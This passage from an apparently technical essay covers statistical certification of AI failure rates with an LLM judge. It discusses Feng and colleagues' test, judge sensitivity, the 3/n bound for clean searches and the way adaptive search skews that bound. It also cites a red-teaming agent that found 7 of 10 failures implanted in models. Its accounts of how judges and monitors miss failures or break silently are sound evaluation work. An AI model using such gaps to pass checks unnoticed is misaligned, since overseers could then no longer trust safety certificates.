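q′ − 1.645 √( q′(1 − q′)/n + τ² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − τ)² a(1 − a)/m₀ )

With 10,000 verdicts, 500 labeled acceptable answers and 50 labeled failures, the example model passes a limit of 5%, because its flag rate of 2.44% is well below the threshold of 5.3%. For a limit of 1%, the threshold drops to 1.8%. Even a model that never failed would have a flag rate of about 2% from false alarms, so it would usually not get a certificate.

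Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of certifying a model at or above the limit is at most the chosen 5% plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow. They describe this as strict control, but the extra term makes the guarantee approximate, and they acknowledge that it may be less accurate when failures are rare. They also derive when the judge helps at all. With unlimited verdicts, their test is more likely than human labels alone to certify a good model only if

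(s − a)² > [ τ² s(1 − s)/θ + (1 − τ)² a(1 − a)/(1 − θ) ] / (θ(1 − θ))

If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the limit is 1% and the judge's sensitivity is 90%, the judge's false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.22%, which is less than half the true failure rate.

Feng and colleagues' experiments used much more frequent failures, with a limit of 25% in the simulations. Other experiments covered toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. False certifications stayed near or below the 5% target. The new test did better than human labels alone when the judge was good and worse when it was poor. PPI usually did better than the new test. Feng and colleagues defend their test as a diagnostic tool, because a team can use it to see which of the judge's error rates is causing the problem.

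In their worked examples, four sets of 25 labels, picked to illustrate different outcomes, gave estimates of 0%, 8%, 16% and 53% for the same judge's false-positive rate. With the last set, the test certified a classifier that was wrong 41% of the time, above the limit of 30%, because the inflated estimate made the judge's many flags look like false alarms. Feng and colleagues advise against using the same labels to choose a judge and then to run the test.

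### When the search finds nothing

If n random tries produce no failures and the judge misses nothing, the bound on the failure rate is simple. A model with failure rate θ gets through n independent tries without a failure with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A model with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such samples. Three hundred clean tries support a claim of "below 1%", and 20,000 support "below 0.015%". The tries must use independently drawn prompts. A thousand answers to ten prompts reveal a lot about those ten and little about the rest.

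A judge that misses failures weakens the bound. If it catches a share s of them, the chance of no true flags is (1 − sθ)ⁿ, and the bound becomes 3/(sn):

| Sensitivity | Bound | Bound after 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3/n | 0.30% |
| 90% | 3.3/n | 0.33% |
| 50% | 6/n | 0.60% |
| 20% | 15/n | 1.5% |

The team also has to estimate the judge's sensitivity. If the judge caught 18 of 20 known failures, a bound that allows for uncertainty in both numbers is about 5.4/n.

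A sensitivity of 20% is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that caught roughly a fifth of the known types of defect and, in one deployment, reported no defects at all. The paper concludes that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge is uninformative. That's too pessimistic if the team knows the sensitivity, since the bound in the table grows only fivefold. But the conclusion holds for a kind of failure the judge may never catch, because the bound grows without limit as s approaches zero.

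An empty list of flags can also be a sign that the judging has failed. With a false-positive rate of 2%, a thousand acceptable answers should produce about 20 flags, and the chance of getting none is about two in a billion. It is more likely that something broke. For example, the software may record a zero whenever it can't read the judge's reply.

None of these bounds apply to n adaptive tries, because the chance of finding nothing then depends on where the search looked. Suppose a pool of 100,000 prompts contains 500 on one subject that always cause a failure. A random sample of 3,000 would almost certainly include some of them, but an adaptive search that gets an early false flag on a prompt about another subject could spend all 3,000 tries on harmless variations of that prompt. The 3/n rule would then give an upper bound of 0.1%, when the true rate is 0.5%. If the search had a good surrogate,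 the bound could instead be looser than necessary, because finding nothing would be stronger evidence of a low failure rate than finding nothing in a random sample of the same size. The empty result alone doesn't show which kind of search it was.

To interpret an empty search, a team needs to know how often the same search succeeds when there is something to find. It can measure this by running the whole procedure on models with implanted failures, as Anthropic's researchers did with the red-teaming agent that found 7 of 10 such behaviors. If the agent had the same success rate on a new model, and the team thought that model had a 50% chance of containing a comparable behavior, an empty search would lower the chance to 23%. But with only ten test cases, the agent's true success rate could be from 35% to 93%, and natural failures may be harder to find than implanted ones. The 2,000 random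 tries set aside earlier would support a firmer claim. If people checked all 2,000 answers and found no failures, the team could report a failure rate below 0.15%, regardless of what the search did with the other 18,000 tries.
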